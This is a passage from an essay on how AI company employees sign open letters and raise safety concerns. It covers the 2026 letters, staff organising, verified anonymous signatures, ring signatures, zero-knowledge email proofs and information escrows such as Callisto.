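Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. The next day, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the total at 1,224, and by early August Willison was quoting 1,324. These are large numbers but small shares of the companies' staff. Andrew Trask, whose count thezvi reproduces, divided each company's signers by its number of employees on LinkedIn. On the evening of 28 July, the shares were 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its AI division, DeepMind. The LinkedIn figures are rough, but the differences between companies are large enough that some error wouldn't erase them.

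Many of the most senior people in the industry signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said that "the names are the story". The organisers evidently agreed. They listed chief scientists and executives first and left most of the anonymous entries until the end, whereas the signers of June 2024 had listed themselves alphabetically.

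Two companies then endorsed the statement. Anthropic said that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, Metz and Ghaffary reported, and Meta declined to comment.

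For most signers, these endorsements probably did more than the length of the list to make retaliation unlikely. An Anthropic manager who wanted to punish a signer would have had to explain why the chief executive had signed the same text. Meta's signers had less protection. Their chief scientist signed, but on the day the list appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the rival companies' talk about AI as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web.

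The organisers also ran less risk than usual. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped put the statement together, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. An AI company cannot dismiss an outside group's staff, so when such a group does some of the drafting and signature collecting, the company has fewer employees to single out.

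Signers have to trust whoever holds the list. The OpenAI employee "roon" appears on the list under that pseudonym, but in a post that thezvi quotes, he said he had signed with his real name and the organisers had thought the pseudonym was cooler. That change harmed nobody, but an organiser who published the real name of someone who had asked to be anonymous could not undo it.

### Safe letters and careful wording

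A sceptic could say that *Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of what employees can safely sign than of whether signing in large numbers protects them. Letters attract many signers partly because they are safe to sign. If a company doesn't punish a thousand signers, their number may have protected them, or the company may not have minded what they signed. Trask's percentages fit the second explanation. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, and lowest at Google, which stayed neutral. But three companies are too few to settle the matter, and Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI.

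Even so, almost a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, including many who worked at the two companies that endorsed the statement. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online or questions from future employers. Others may have doubted that a company's approval would last.

The sceptic can also object that organisers soften the wording to win signers. Thezvi admired the statement and described how its wording attracted support. The organisers asked for preparation now and left the decision about whether to slow down for later. They wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. People could therefore sign without agreeing that the danger was close or even what it was. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found the language careful and slightly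 vague. She quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause.

Some signers added comments that show how much disagreement the wording covered. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Lauren Deason of Meta said she would need much more clarity about what the central phrase meant.

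Some dilution is unavoidable when a letter needs many signers. If nine in ten potential signers accept any given claim, and their objections to different claims are unrelated, a letter with one claim keeps 90% of them and a letter with ten keeps 35%. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which leading AI researchers and executives signed in 2023, has only one sentence, which calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority. The centre explained that people found such concerns difficult to voice and that it kept the statement short to help them.

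Specific facts are harder still to include, because most signers would have to take a colleague's word for them. The OpenAI letter of 2023 is a partial exception. Its signers wrote that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Only people in that conversation could confirm this, so most of the 700 signed on trust. They did so while their own managers were backing the letter.

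Reporters can misstate even a carefully worded statement. *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Gold began her report by saying that its signers had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Someone who signed because the request was mild could have had to explain to a manager why they wanted a slowdown.

The executives' signatures helped protect the employees but also made the statement somewhat less credible. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. Other critics suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Neither criticism would make much sense if only ordinary employees had signed. Once their chief executives signed too, readers could no longer easily tell whether the statement was a warning from staff or company policy.

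Supporters of mass letters can accept most of this and still think the letters worth signing. A general statement is a poor way to report a failed safety test, but it can help someone report one later by showing them which colleagues are likely to back them. Signers can also add their own comments. By the end of the first day, seventy had done so under their own names, and some described what they saw at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Anthropic had already published similar findings, so he was not revealing a secret, but his comment was more concrete than anything in the shared text.

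This suggests that the few people who know a fact firsthand could disclose it, while a large group signs a separate text saying that these witnesses should be able to speak safely. The witnesses can then give their full evidence without asking supporters to vouch for something they never saw. The witnesses still risk retaliation, and how much their supporters help depends on what they would do if the company dismissed one of the witnesses.

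### Staff organising in September 2026

A letter of a few sentences commits its signers to nothing further, and in September 2026 some AI company staff tried to build something more lasting. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, messages soon circulated among his colleagues. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of them wrote approvingly. Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development.

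Within days others spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, compared the statements to a dam breaking, and said that people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist.

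The sequence resembles Granovetter's model, with Coxon as the person who acts alone. But Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July statement by name, which may have made it easier for them to say something stronger six weeks later. They may also just be the sort of people who do both, and four cases are too few to tell. The Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed many researchers, which could have lowered everyone's threshold at once.

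On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had started as an informal group. It wanted better safeguards, and it wanted staff to be able to act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who were wondering whether to leave their jobs to also consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed. As with the 2024 letter, the public face of the effort was someone the company could no longer fire. Astral Codex Ten reported that the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise, possibly including methods from the labour movement.

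A standing group could fix some of the weaknesses of a one-off letter. Its members would already know each other when something went wrong, so they would not have to find a first signer under pressure. They could also agree beforehand on what to do if an employer punished one of them, and the employer would have to take that threat more seriously than a list of sympathetic names. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a dozen top researchers might be enough, because a company would rather negotiate than lose them. That is far fewer than a thousand, but it assumes that the dozen would really leave and give up their pay and equity. Some staff joked to the New York Times that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, and an employer may well doubt that people who sign so often would resign over any one of them.

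OpenAI's employees won at least one dispute with the company's president that autumn. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes it using internal Slack messages. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published the same day, describes elite researchers as the leaders of the wider movement. Employers most need to keep these researchers, so their success is weak evidence that a recruiter or a junior engineer could safely do the same.

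## The case for anonymous signatures that someone has verified

An employee who is easy to replace may fully agree with a letter and still have good reason not to sign it by name. Supporters of verified anonymous signatures think such employees can still add insiders' credibility to a letter if someone trustworthy checks that each of them is real, so that readers have to trust one checker instead of hundreds of strangers.

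A published name lets readers confirm that a signer exists, works where the letter claims and has signed only once. A checker can confirm all of this privately, but readers still won't know how much weight to give the signer's view. "Current Google employee" might describe a researcher who trains the company's models or someone who sells advertising. An organiser could publish job titles too, but each added detail makes the signer easier to identify.

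The usual checks on open letters rely on names being public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs many letters about AI, puts every signature it publishes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the signer or can link to a public declaration of having signed. Some organisers also ask existing signers to help vet new ones. An anonymous signer can't make a public declaration, and colleagues can't vet someone whose name they don't know. The organisers of an anonymous letter therefore have to collect private evidence and hold it, at least briefly.

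### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The largest test of this method among AI company staff came from a dispute over military contracts. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would have forced military contractors to cut ties with it. Meanwhile, his department was negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

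In late February, Google and OpenAI employees began signing an open letter that asked both companies to refuse what Anthropic had refused. The signers accused the government of playing on each company's fear that its rival would agree first. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their claim that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They wanted to create common knowledge across the two companies, and anonymous signatures can partly do this. An OpenAI employee who trusts the verification learns how many people at Google agree, but not whom to contact.

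On the evening of 26 February, the letter had just over 200 signatures. Two days later it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The highest exact count in the press is 957, on 4 March, from the Korean newspaper report *우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026). The February signers were about 0.3% of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and roughly 1% of OpenAI's, based on Axios's figures of nearly 200,000 and fewer than 10,000 employees.

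About half of the February letter's signers were anonymous when it had just over 450 signatures, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Five months later, less than a quarter of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous. One likely reason is that the February signers were trying to influence their employers' unfinished negotiation, while the July statement's signers included several chief scientists and a chief executive. Without the anonymous option, the February letter might have had only half as many signatures, though some anonymous signers might have used their names instead.

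### What the letter achieved

Neither company held to the position that the signers wanted. On 27 February Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, Engadget reported. OpenAI then quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon allowing "all lawful use", and Google followed in April.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives the best account of the aftermath. OpenAI's deal led to dissent among its staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the agreement, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got"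 (Fortune, 2026). The letter may have contributed to the renegotiation, but customers were leaving at the same time, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Google conceded less. Its contract says that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording is not enforceable against the Pentagon. Nearly 600 employees signed another letter against the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand, according to a Google DeepMind researcher who asked not to be named. Management told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

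Anonymity may have weakened the signers' position, but even a fully named letter might have failed. Conditions had changed since 2018, when a staff revolt helped persuade Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, pointed to layoffs and said the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Competitors had also accepted similar terms.

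The loss of those internal channels also makes an outside letter more useful. The DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the second letter because nobody was discussing the deal internally. Staff who can't easily find each other at work can still see on a public website how many colleagues have signed, as long as they trust the count.

### How the organisers checked a signer

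The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" did not work for Google or OpenAI, and they said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Their procedure for anonymous signers had four steps.

1. The signer proved where they worked by using a work email address, logging in to the form with a work account or showing a staff badge.
2. One organiser reviewed the evidence.
3. The organisers deleted the signer's name and email address within 24 hours.
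4. The website added a line that gave only the signer's status and employer, such as "current employee" and "Google".

Each method of proof has a weakness. A work email address is good evidence of current employment, because companies normally close the accounts of people who leave, but it doesn't help former employees. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reports that the signers included former employees, who would have needed some other proof. A badge can be forged or out of date, and the reviewer has to judge it by eye. It may also show the signer's face and staff number, which the reviewer doesn't need to know.

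A single reviewer limits the number of people who could leak a name, but nobody checks the reviewer's work. If two people had to approve each signature independently, they would probably catch more forgeries, though twice as many people would know who had signed.

The organisers disclosed one false signature and two duplicate submissions. Three errors among 957 signatures would be about 0.3%, far too few to affect the letter's message, but these are only the errors that somebody noticed. Disclosing them still gives readers a reason to trust the organisers, because a dishonest organiser would have kept quiet. By contrast, the signers of the June 2024 letter never said whether anyone had checked their anonymous entries.

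### Deleting the evidence

The third step, deleting signers' details, protects them but can make the count too high. Suppose an engineer signs anonymously on Monday, and the organiser deletes her details on Tuesday. If she signs again on Thursday, the organiser has nothing to compare her address with and adds a second line. She might do this honestly, because she forgot she had signed or because she decided to sign by name after all. In the second case, the organiser can't tell that one of the anonymous lines should be removed.

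An organiser who kept every name until the letter closed could catch these duplicates, but would hold a complete list of people who had asked to stay hidden. If 957 people signed evenly over a week and half were anonymous, that list would reach nearly 480 names. If the organiser deleted each name after a day, the list would hold only about 70 at a time. A hacker who broke in once would find far fewer names, and a court could not make the organiser hand over records that no longer existed.

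The organiser could detect duplicates by keeping only a scrambled version of each address, known as a hash, because the same address always produces the same hash. Nobody can simply run the calculation backwards to get the address, but an employer with a directory of its 200,000 staff could hash every address in moments and see which results matched. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. If the organiser deleted the key when the letter closed, nobody could then match the hashes to a directory. Until then, signers would depend on the organiser to protect the key as carefully as a list of names.

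Deletion also makes a later audit impossible. If a company claimed that a hundred of the anonymous signers were fake, the organisers could describe their procedure but could no longer produce the evidence. An outsider, such as a journalist or a lawyer, could partly solve this by checking a random sample of signatures before the organisers delete the details. If 5% of entries were false, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. The people in the sample would then have to trust the outsider too.

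### Whom the signer has to trust

An anonymous signer leaves traces that a person who merely agrees with the letter does not. The most obvious are the details held by the organiser, who has to be honest about deleting them and competent enough to do it. Deleting a row from a spreadsheet may leave the name in the file's earlier versions, in a notification email or on a synchronised laptop, none of which the signer can see.

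The companies that host the form and carry the email may also keep backups and records of who connected and when, and an organiser's promise to delete within 24 hours doesn't bind them.

The employer's own systems may be the greatest danger, because signers are hiding from their employer. A confirmation message sent to a work address passes through the company's mail servers. A work laptop may record the visit to the letter's website, and logging in to an outside form with a work account can leave an entry that an administrator can read. None of this proves that a person signed, since many people visit the site out of curiosity, but a confirmation email comes close. A Google employee who used a work account to fill in a Google-hosted form would be relying on one company as employer, email provider and host.

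A photograph of a badge, sent from a personal phone over a home connection, avoids the employer's systems almost entirely, but it also gives the organiser the most revealing evidence. Signers therefore have to decide whether the organiser or the employer worries them more, and for most it will be the employer.

### Ring signatures

Cryptographers have tried to remove the need to trust an organiser with names. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman proposed the ring signature, using the example of a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's misconduct. The journalist must be sure the information comes from the cabinet, but nobody should be able to tell which member sent it.

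This kind of signature relies on pairs of keys. Each group member has a public key, which anyone can use to turn one number into another, and a private key, which reverses that step and is held only by its owner. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work at the same company and have all published their public keys. Ben wants to sign a letter as "one of the three of us". In this simplified version, all numbers have at most two digits, and anyone adding them keeps only the last two digits of the sum.

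A public formula turns the text of the letter into a target, say 50. Ben picks a random number for Ana and puts it through her public key, which gives 83. He does the same for Chloe and gets 41. These add up to 124, and dropping the hundreds digit leaves 24, so he needs 26 from his own key to reach 50. He uses his private key to find the number that his public key turns into 26. He then publishes the three starting numbers, one beside each name.

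A reader puts each starting number through the matching public key, gets 83, 26 and 41, adds them to make 150 and keeps the last two digits, 50. The result matches the letter, so someone with one of the three private keys must have signed. An outsider could choose starting numbers for all three names but would have no practical way to make the result match without reversing at least one of the keys. Ben's starting number looks as random as the others, so the reader can't tell which of the three signed.

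The real scheme uses numbers hundreds of digits long and mixes them one after another in a closed loop, because a plain sum would be easier to forge. The method is named after this loop. A ring signature hides more than the sailors' round-robin did, because it reveals only who could have signed.

Ben did not need an organiser, or permission from Ana or Chloe. That makes a ring signature easy to produce at short notice, but it also puts two colleagues under suspicion without their consent. Sunoo Park and Adam Sealfon's *It Wasn't Me!* (2019) includes a design that lets a member who did not sign prove it. The design is fairer to Ana and Chloe but worse for Ben, because his employer could ask all three for that proof and he would be the only one unable to give it.

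### Counting signers without naming them

An ordinary ring signature shows only that at least one member of the group signed. One employee could produce fifty of them under the same letter, so they can't show how many people signed.

A threshold ring signature proves that at least *t* members of a listed group signed, without showing which ones. With a list of 200 engineers and a threshold of 30, for example, a reader would know that at least 30 of them had signed. Emmanuel Bresson, Jacques Stern and Michael Szydlo gave an early design in 2002. Their design requires the signers to cooperate to produce the signature, so somebody still has to find 30 willing people and the first-mover problem remains. Later designs let people contribute separately, without learning who the other signers are.

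Linkable ring signatures, which Joseph Liu, Victor Wei and Duncan Wong proposed in 2004, reveal when someone has signed twice. Each signature carries a tag determined by the signer's private key. If a letter receives signatures with the tags 17, 42 and 17, readers know that two people signed and one of them signed twice, but they can't connect either tag to a name. The organiser gets a reliable count without ever having a list of names to delete, a protection that a human reviewer could not offer the February signers.

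The tag also creates a new risk, because anyone who obtains an employee's private key can calculate that employee's tag and look for it under the letter. A company laptop is therefore a poor place to keep the key. An employer could also press its staff to reveal their tags. Each non-signer who did so would clear themselves and narrow the search to those who refused.

The cryptocurrency Monero has relied heavily on linkable ring signatures to hide which of several coins a person is spending, while the tag stops anyone from spending the same coin twice. Malte Möser, Kyle Soska and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain*, studied early payments that mixed the real coin with at least one decoy. In about 62% of cases, they could find the real coin by eliminating decoys known to have been spent elsewhere. The signatures were sound, but other information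 had ruled out the rest of the ring. Signers face a similar risk, because an employer could rule out colleagues who were on leave or had publicly attacked the letter.

No well-known letter by AI company staff has used a ring signature. A practical obstacle is that every member of the ring needs a public key that readers can connect to them. Many software engineers have one, because the code-hosting site GitHub publishes keys that its users upload, but most recruiters and policy staff don't. A ring limited to people with such keys would leave out many of the people with the most reason to hide.

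### Proving a work address without revealing it

Most employees have a work email address, which they can use in a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I have an email that this company's server signed, and the sender's address belongs to the company".

Many companies' mail servers add a digital signature to outgoing messages so that recipients can detect forgeries. To sign a letter anonymously, an employee can take a message they once sent from work and run a program on their own computer that checks the server's signature and the ending of the address. The program then produces a proof tied to the letter's text, so nobody can reuse it for another letter. Readers check the proof against the company's public key, but neither they nor the organiser sees the address or the message. The employee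 also doesn't need a confirmation email, which could raise suspicion.

A message's signature stays valid after its sender has left, so if the label is "current employee", the proof also has to show that the message is recent. Double signing is harder to prevent. If the program makes a tag from the email address alone, the employer can calculate the tag for everyone in its directory, just as it could with hashes. If it makes the tag from a particular message, a person with two messages can sign twice. A secret that each employee registers once would solve both problems, but somebody would have to run the registration and make sure nobody registers twice.

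Some of these tools are already available. The open-source project ZK Email provides software for making such proofs. StealthNote, a message board, lets people post anonymously as members of their organisation. It relies on the signed token that Google issues when someone logs in with a work account. Google can see that they logged in, though not what they posted, so StealthNote would not suit Google's own employees.

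EthSystems' *Resilient Civic Participation* proposes a petition with no list of signers. Each person proves their eligibility and can sign only once. A relay combines many signatures into a single proof on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The public record shows how many people of each class signed and whether the petition succeeded. EthSystems designed it for citizens who fear what a future government might do with a list, but an employee might have the same fear about a future chief executive. An outside body would still need to issue the credentials that prove eligibility.

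Nekrasov, Iland and colleagues introduced SecurePost in 2017 for journalists and activists who post on social media as a group. Members post through an intermediary that hides who they are, and a code attached to each post lets readers check that it is authentic and unaltered. The group can revoke a member's key. A standing staff coalition might find this more useful than a petition, because it could keep issuing statements without revealing which member wrote each one.

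Shroyer's *Wispy* describes a protocol for anonymous messages and polls, using the example of junior academics who fear that senior colleagues could make them lose their jobs. Potential signers could use such a private poll to learn how much support they had before anyone drafted a letter. Shroyer also considers how anonymity makes it harder to keep discussion respectful, which matters in a group whose members can't tell who is being abusive.

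### What verification cannot hide

For a letter of opinion from a large company, a careful human reviewer is probably good enough. The February procedure produced a believable count, and volunteers could manage it. Most people understand what it means to trust someone to delete an email, but few could check a cryptographic program for mistakes. A flaw in such a program could also be worse than a careless organiser, because anyone may copy a public proof and study it for years. Cryptography is more attractive when signers have no organiser they trust, or when they expect an employer or government to try to obtain the list.

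Neither method hides signers well when only a few people could have known what the letter discloses. If a letter describes a failed safety test that only six engineers saw, one of them could sign it with a ring of 600 employees, but her employer could rule out the other 594. A threshold signature showing that at least four people had signed would make the account more convincing to outsiders, but the employer would also learn that most of the six had taken part.

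Verifying a signer's employment does not verify what the letter says. A reviewer can use a badge or work email address to confirm that someone works at OpenAI, but not that they were in the room when a decision was made. To establish that, the reviewer would need documents or a detailed account from the signer, which are much more revealing than a badge.

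## The case for holding reports until others make the same one

Verification protects people who have decided to sign, but it does less for someone who has seen something worrying and doesn't know whether anybody else would report it. Supporters of information escrows say such a person should not have to report first to find out. An escrow keeps the person's report sealed until enough others match it, and if none do, the employer never learns that it exists.

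### How an information escrow works

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) develops the idea mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A student harassed by a professor may stay silent because a lone complaint is her word against his. Under the proposal, she deposits her complaint with an independent escrow agent, who holds it until another complaint names the same professor. The agent then sends both to the university together.

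Before the release, the professor and the university learn nothing. The student doesn't know whether her deposit is the first or the one that will trigger the release, so she gains nothing by waiting for someone else to file. Once two reports match, the investigators receive both names and both accounts, and the professor has to answer two people instead of one.

A match can also settle doubts. Ayres and Unkovic point out that some victims are unsure whether they were harassed, and become surer when they learn someone else objected to the same behaviour. An engineer may be just as unsure whether a skipped safety test was a serious breach or a routine exception.

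Escrows have a mixed record with other kinds of secrets. In 2004, 773 people at Yale entered 5,143 crushes into an escrow that revealed only mutual ones, and it matched 856 couples. In Nebraska, litigants deposited 252 offers in an escrow for settling lawsuits, but only one case settled, apparently because the other side rarely made an offer too.

To estimate an escrow's effect on harassment complaints, Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who each harassed between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow. With one, 15% of the victims who would have stayed silent made a deposit, but so did 5% of those who would have complained openly. The chance that the university investigated a harasser rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. Nearly three-quarters of deposits went unmatched when the escrow required two matching complaints, and 97.1% did when it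 required three.

The escrow helped because so many victims had been silent. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain openly, the escrow slightly lowered the chance of an investigation, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because there were fewer silent victims to draw out and more open complaints to lose. Their inputs were guesses based on informal conversations with professors and students, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size. An escrow may help at AI companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations.

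### Callisto

The best-known working escrow is Callisto, a nonprofit service for survivors of sexual assault at American colleges. An earlier version that colleges offered to their students, Callisto Campus, sent reports to the college when a second student named the same perpetrator. According to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*, survivors who used it were six times more likely to report their assault. People who sign up for a reporting service may be more likely to report anyway, so this figure does not show how much difference the matching made.

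The present version, Callisto Vault, sends nothing to the college. Anyone with an active college email address can create an account. A survivor enters the state where the assault happened and details that identify the perpetrator, such as a phone number, email address or social media account. In Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*, Tracy de Tomasi of Callisto says that the software encrypts these details before they reach its servers and keeps them encrypted until there is a match. When two survivors identify the same perpetrator, Callisto offers them free and confidential legal advice, whether or not they go on to report.

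Callisto opened the service to every American college in autumn 2023. By April 2025 people had created accounts on 477 campuses, according to Callisto's *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025). The service has found matches, some of them between three or more survivors who named the same perpetrator. These figures show how widely the service has spread, but they don't include how often a deposit finds a match, which would be a better test of the method.

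Callisto also has an easier matching problem than a workplace escrow would, because it can match phone numbers, which are the same whoever types them. Two engineers who saw the same failed test might file it under different labels, such as "test fraud" and "misleading the public", and a program matching identical labels would miss the connection. With broader labels, it would pair people whose complaints had little to do with each other. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), which proposes an escrow design, favours exact matching because a false match could reveal a report too early.

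### Why independent reports are more convincing

Suppose an investigator thinks the odds are 1 to 10 that a company hid a failed test. An employee then reports that it did. The investigator judges that the employee would report this 50% of the time if the company had hidden the test and 10% of the time if it had not. The report is five times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 5, to 5 to 10, which is a probability of one in three.

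If a second employee who has never discussed the matter with the first makes the same report, the odds rise by another factor of 5. Together the two reports multiply the odds by 25, which brings them to 25 to 10, or a probability of about 71%.

Now suppose that the first employee writes a statement and asks the second to sign it. The second would sign 80% of the time if the company hid the test, but out of loyalty he would sign 40% of the time even if it had not. His signature therefore only doubles the odds that the company hid the test, so the two names multiply those odds by 10 and bring the probability to 50%. If he would sign anything his colleague wrote, his signature adds no evidence.

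Sealed reports protect this independence, because nobody can copy an account they have not seen. They can't guarantee it, since two friends could agree on a story and file it separately, and two honest people may have relied on the same mistaken rumour. An investigator should therefore look for a common source before multiplying by 25. An advantage of a joint statement is that its writers can correct each other's mistakes before anyone else reads it.

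### Retaliation and false reports

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an authority that depends on a potential whistleblower to report misbehaviour. The wrongdoer can't read the whistleblower's message but can see whether the authority intervenes, and threatens to retaliate if it does. If the authority acts only on reports, every intervention reveals that the whistleblower spoke. A strong enough threat then keeps the whistleblower quiet, and the authority may mistake the silence for good behaviour.

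Their solution is to make an intervention weaker evidence that somebody reported. Suppose one department in ten has an informant who reports. An inspector visits half of those departments and a random quarter of the others. Visits that follow a report cover 5% of all departments, and visits without one cover 22.5%, so only about 18% of the visited departments had an informant. A manager who punished the most likely informant after every visit would usually punish someone who had not reported anything. However, the inspector has to leave half the reports uninspected and make many visits that nobody asked for.

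An earlier version of the paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), advises authorities to get people to complain first and then step up enforcement, without making each intervention more revealing. The inspector could start by visiting 5% of departments with a report and 2.5% of the rest, and later raise both rates together.

An ordinary escrow hides unmatched reports, but it doesn't provide this kind of cover for matched ones. If only a match can trigger an investigation, an employer under investigation can infer that at least two people reported. A regulator that receives matched reports could restore some doubt by also making routine inspections.

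Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, found another problem when there are several potential accusers. An offender who faces severe punishment has a reason to limit how many people he wrongs, because several true reports would convict him. A victim may then infer that he has probably spared the others, so nobody will support her. People also report partly because they expect others to, and not only because of what happened to them. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and offences become common. They propose lighter punishment as one remedy. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, reached a similar result for courts that pool several accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one offence.

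This argument fits harassment, where each victim knows about a different act, better than it fits a failed test that several engineers watched. The engineers have good reason to think their colleagues know what they know. But an employer could make them unsure of this by dividing up information so that few people see the same thing. Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that companies increasingly compartmentalize information.

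Requiring a match discourages some false reports, because a person who invents a story has little reason to expect a stranger to invent the same one, but it may encourage others. Ayres and Unkovic worry that a disgruntled student who would not dare to accuse a professor alone might feel safer depositing a false complaint. Someone could also file a false complaint just to see whether it triggered a release. To discourage this, they would make depositors wait a year or two before withdrawing a complaint.

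### Conditional open letters

An organiser can apply the same kind of condition to a letter. She shows colleagues a finished text and promises to publish it only if, say, 200 of them sign by the end of the month. If only 150 do, she deletes the names, and nobody else learns who signed. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

Signers could also set their own conditions, an option that Ayres and Unkovic considered for complaints. Suppose four employees will each let their name appear only if the letter has enough signatures. The first requires at least two, the second three, and the third and fourth both require four. When the first three have signed, the organiser can't publish, because the third requires four signatures. Once the fourth signs, all the conditions are met and the organiser can publish.

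In one of Granovetter's hypothetical crowds of 100, only one person acts, because everyone else is waiting for more people to act first. A letter that takes effect only if enough people sign could collect all 100 signatures from that crowd, because nobody has to see others act before joining.

Ayres and Unkovic thought that letting people choose how many matching reports to require would be hard to explain and would probably lead to fewer investigations. That is less of a drawback for a letter, which needs many signatures anyway. Signers could also specify where the other signatures must come from. An employee of Meta might care more about fifty signatures from Meta than a thousand from other companies.

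No letter by AI company staff is publicly known to have used such a condition. Signers would still have to trust the organiser to count honestly and to delete the names if too few people signed. If management heard that the letter had failed, they might also conclude that few people cared, when many had not been asked. A conditional letter addresses only the fear of standing alone. Because everyone signs the same text, the signatures are not independent evidence for its claims.

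### When the operator is dishonest

An escrow agent holds the information an employer would most like to see. A dishonest agent could read reports early, pass them on or ignore a match. Cryptographers have tried to reduce this danger by dividing the agent's job among several organisations.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab designed such a system for Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers in technology companies and government. Trapp describes how it works in *Selfhood in the Shadows*. The reporter's device encrypts the report so that only a chosen recipient, such as a lawyer at Psst, can read it. The device then splits the encrypted report into pieces and sends them to servers run by different organisations. When enough matching reports have arrived, the servers send their pieces to the recipient, who can rebuild the reports even if some servers don't cooperate.

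For example, suppose the encrypted report is the number 7. The device picks a random number, say 5, and adds it once for the first server, twice for the second and three times for the third, so the servers' pieces are 12, 17 and 22. Any two servers can recover the report. The first two can subtract 12 from 17 to get 5, then subtract 5 from 12 to get 7. A server with only the 12 can't work out whether the report was 7 and the random number 5, or the report was 3 and the random number 9, or some other pair that adds up to 12. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides even the rough size of the report.

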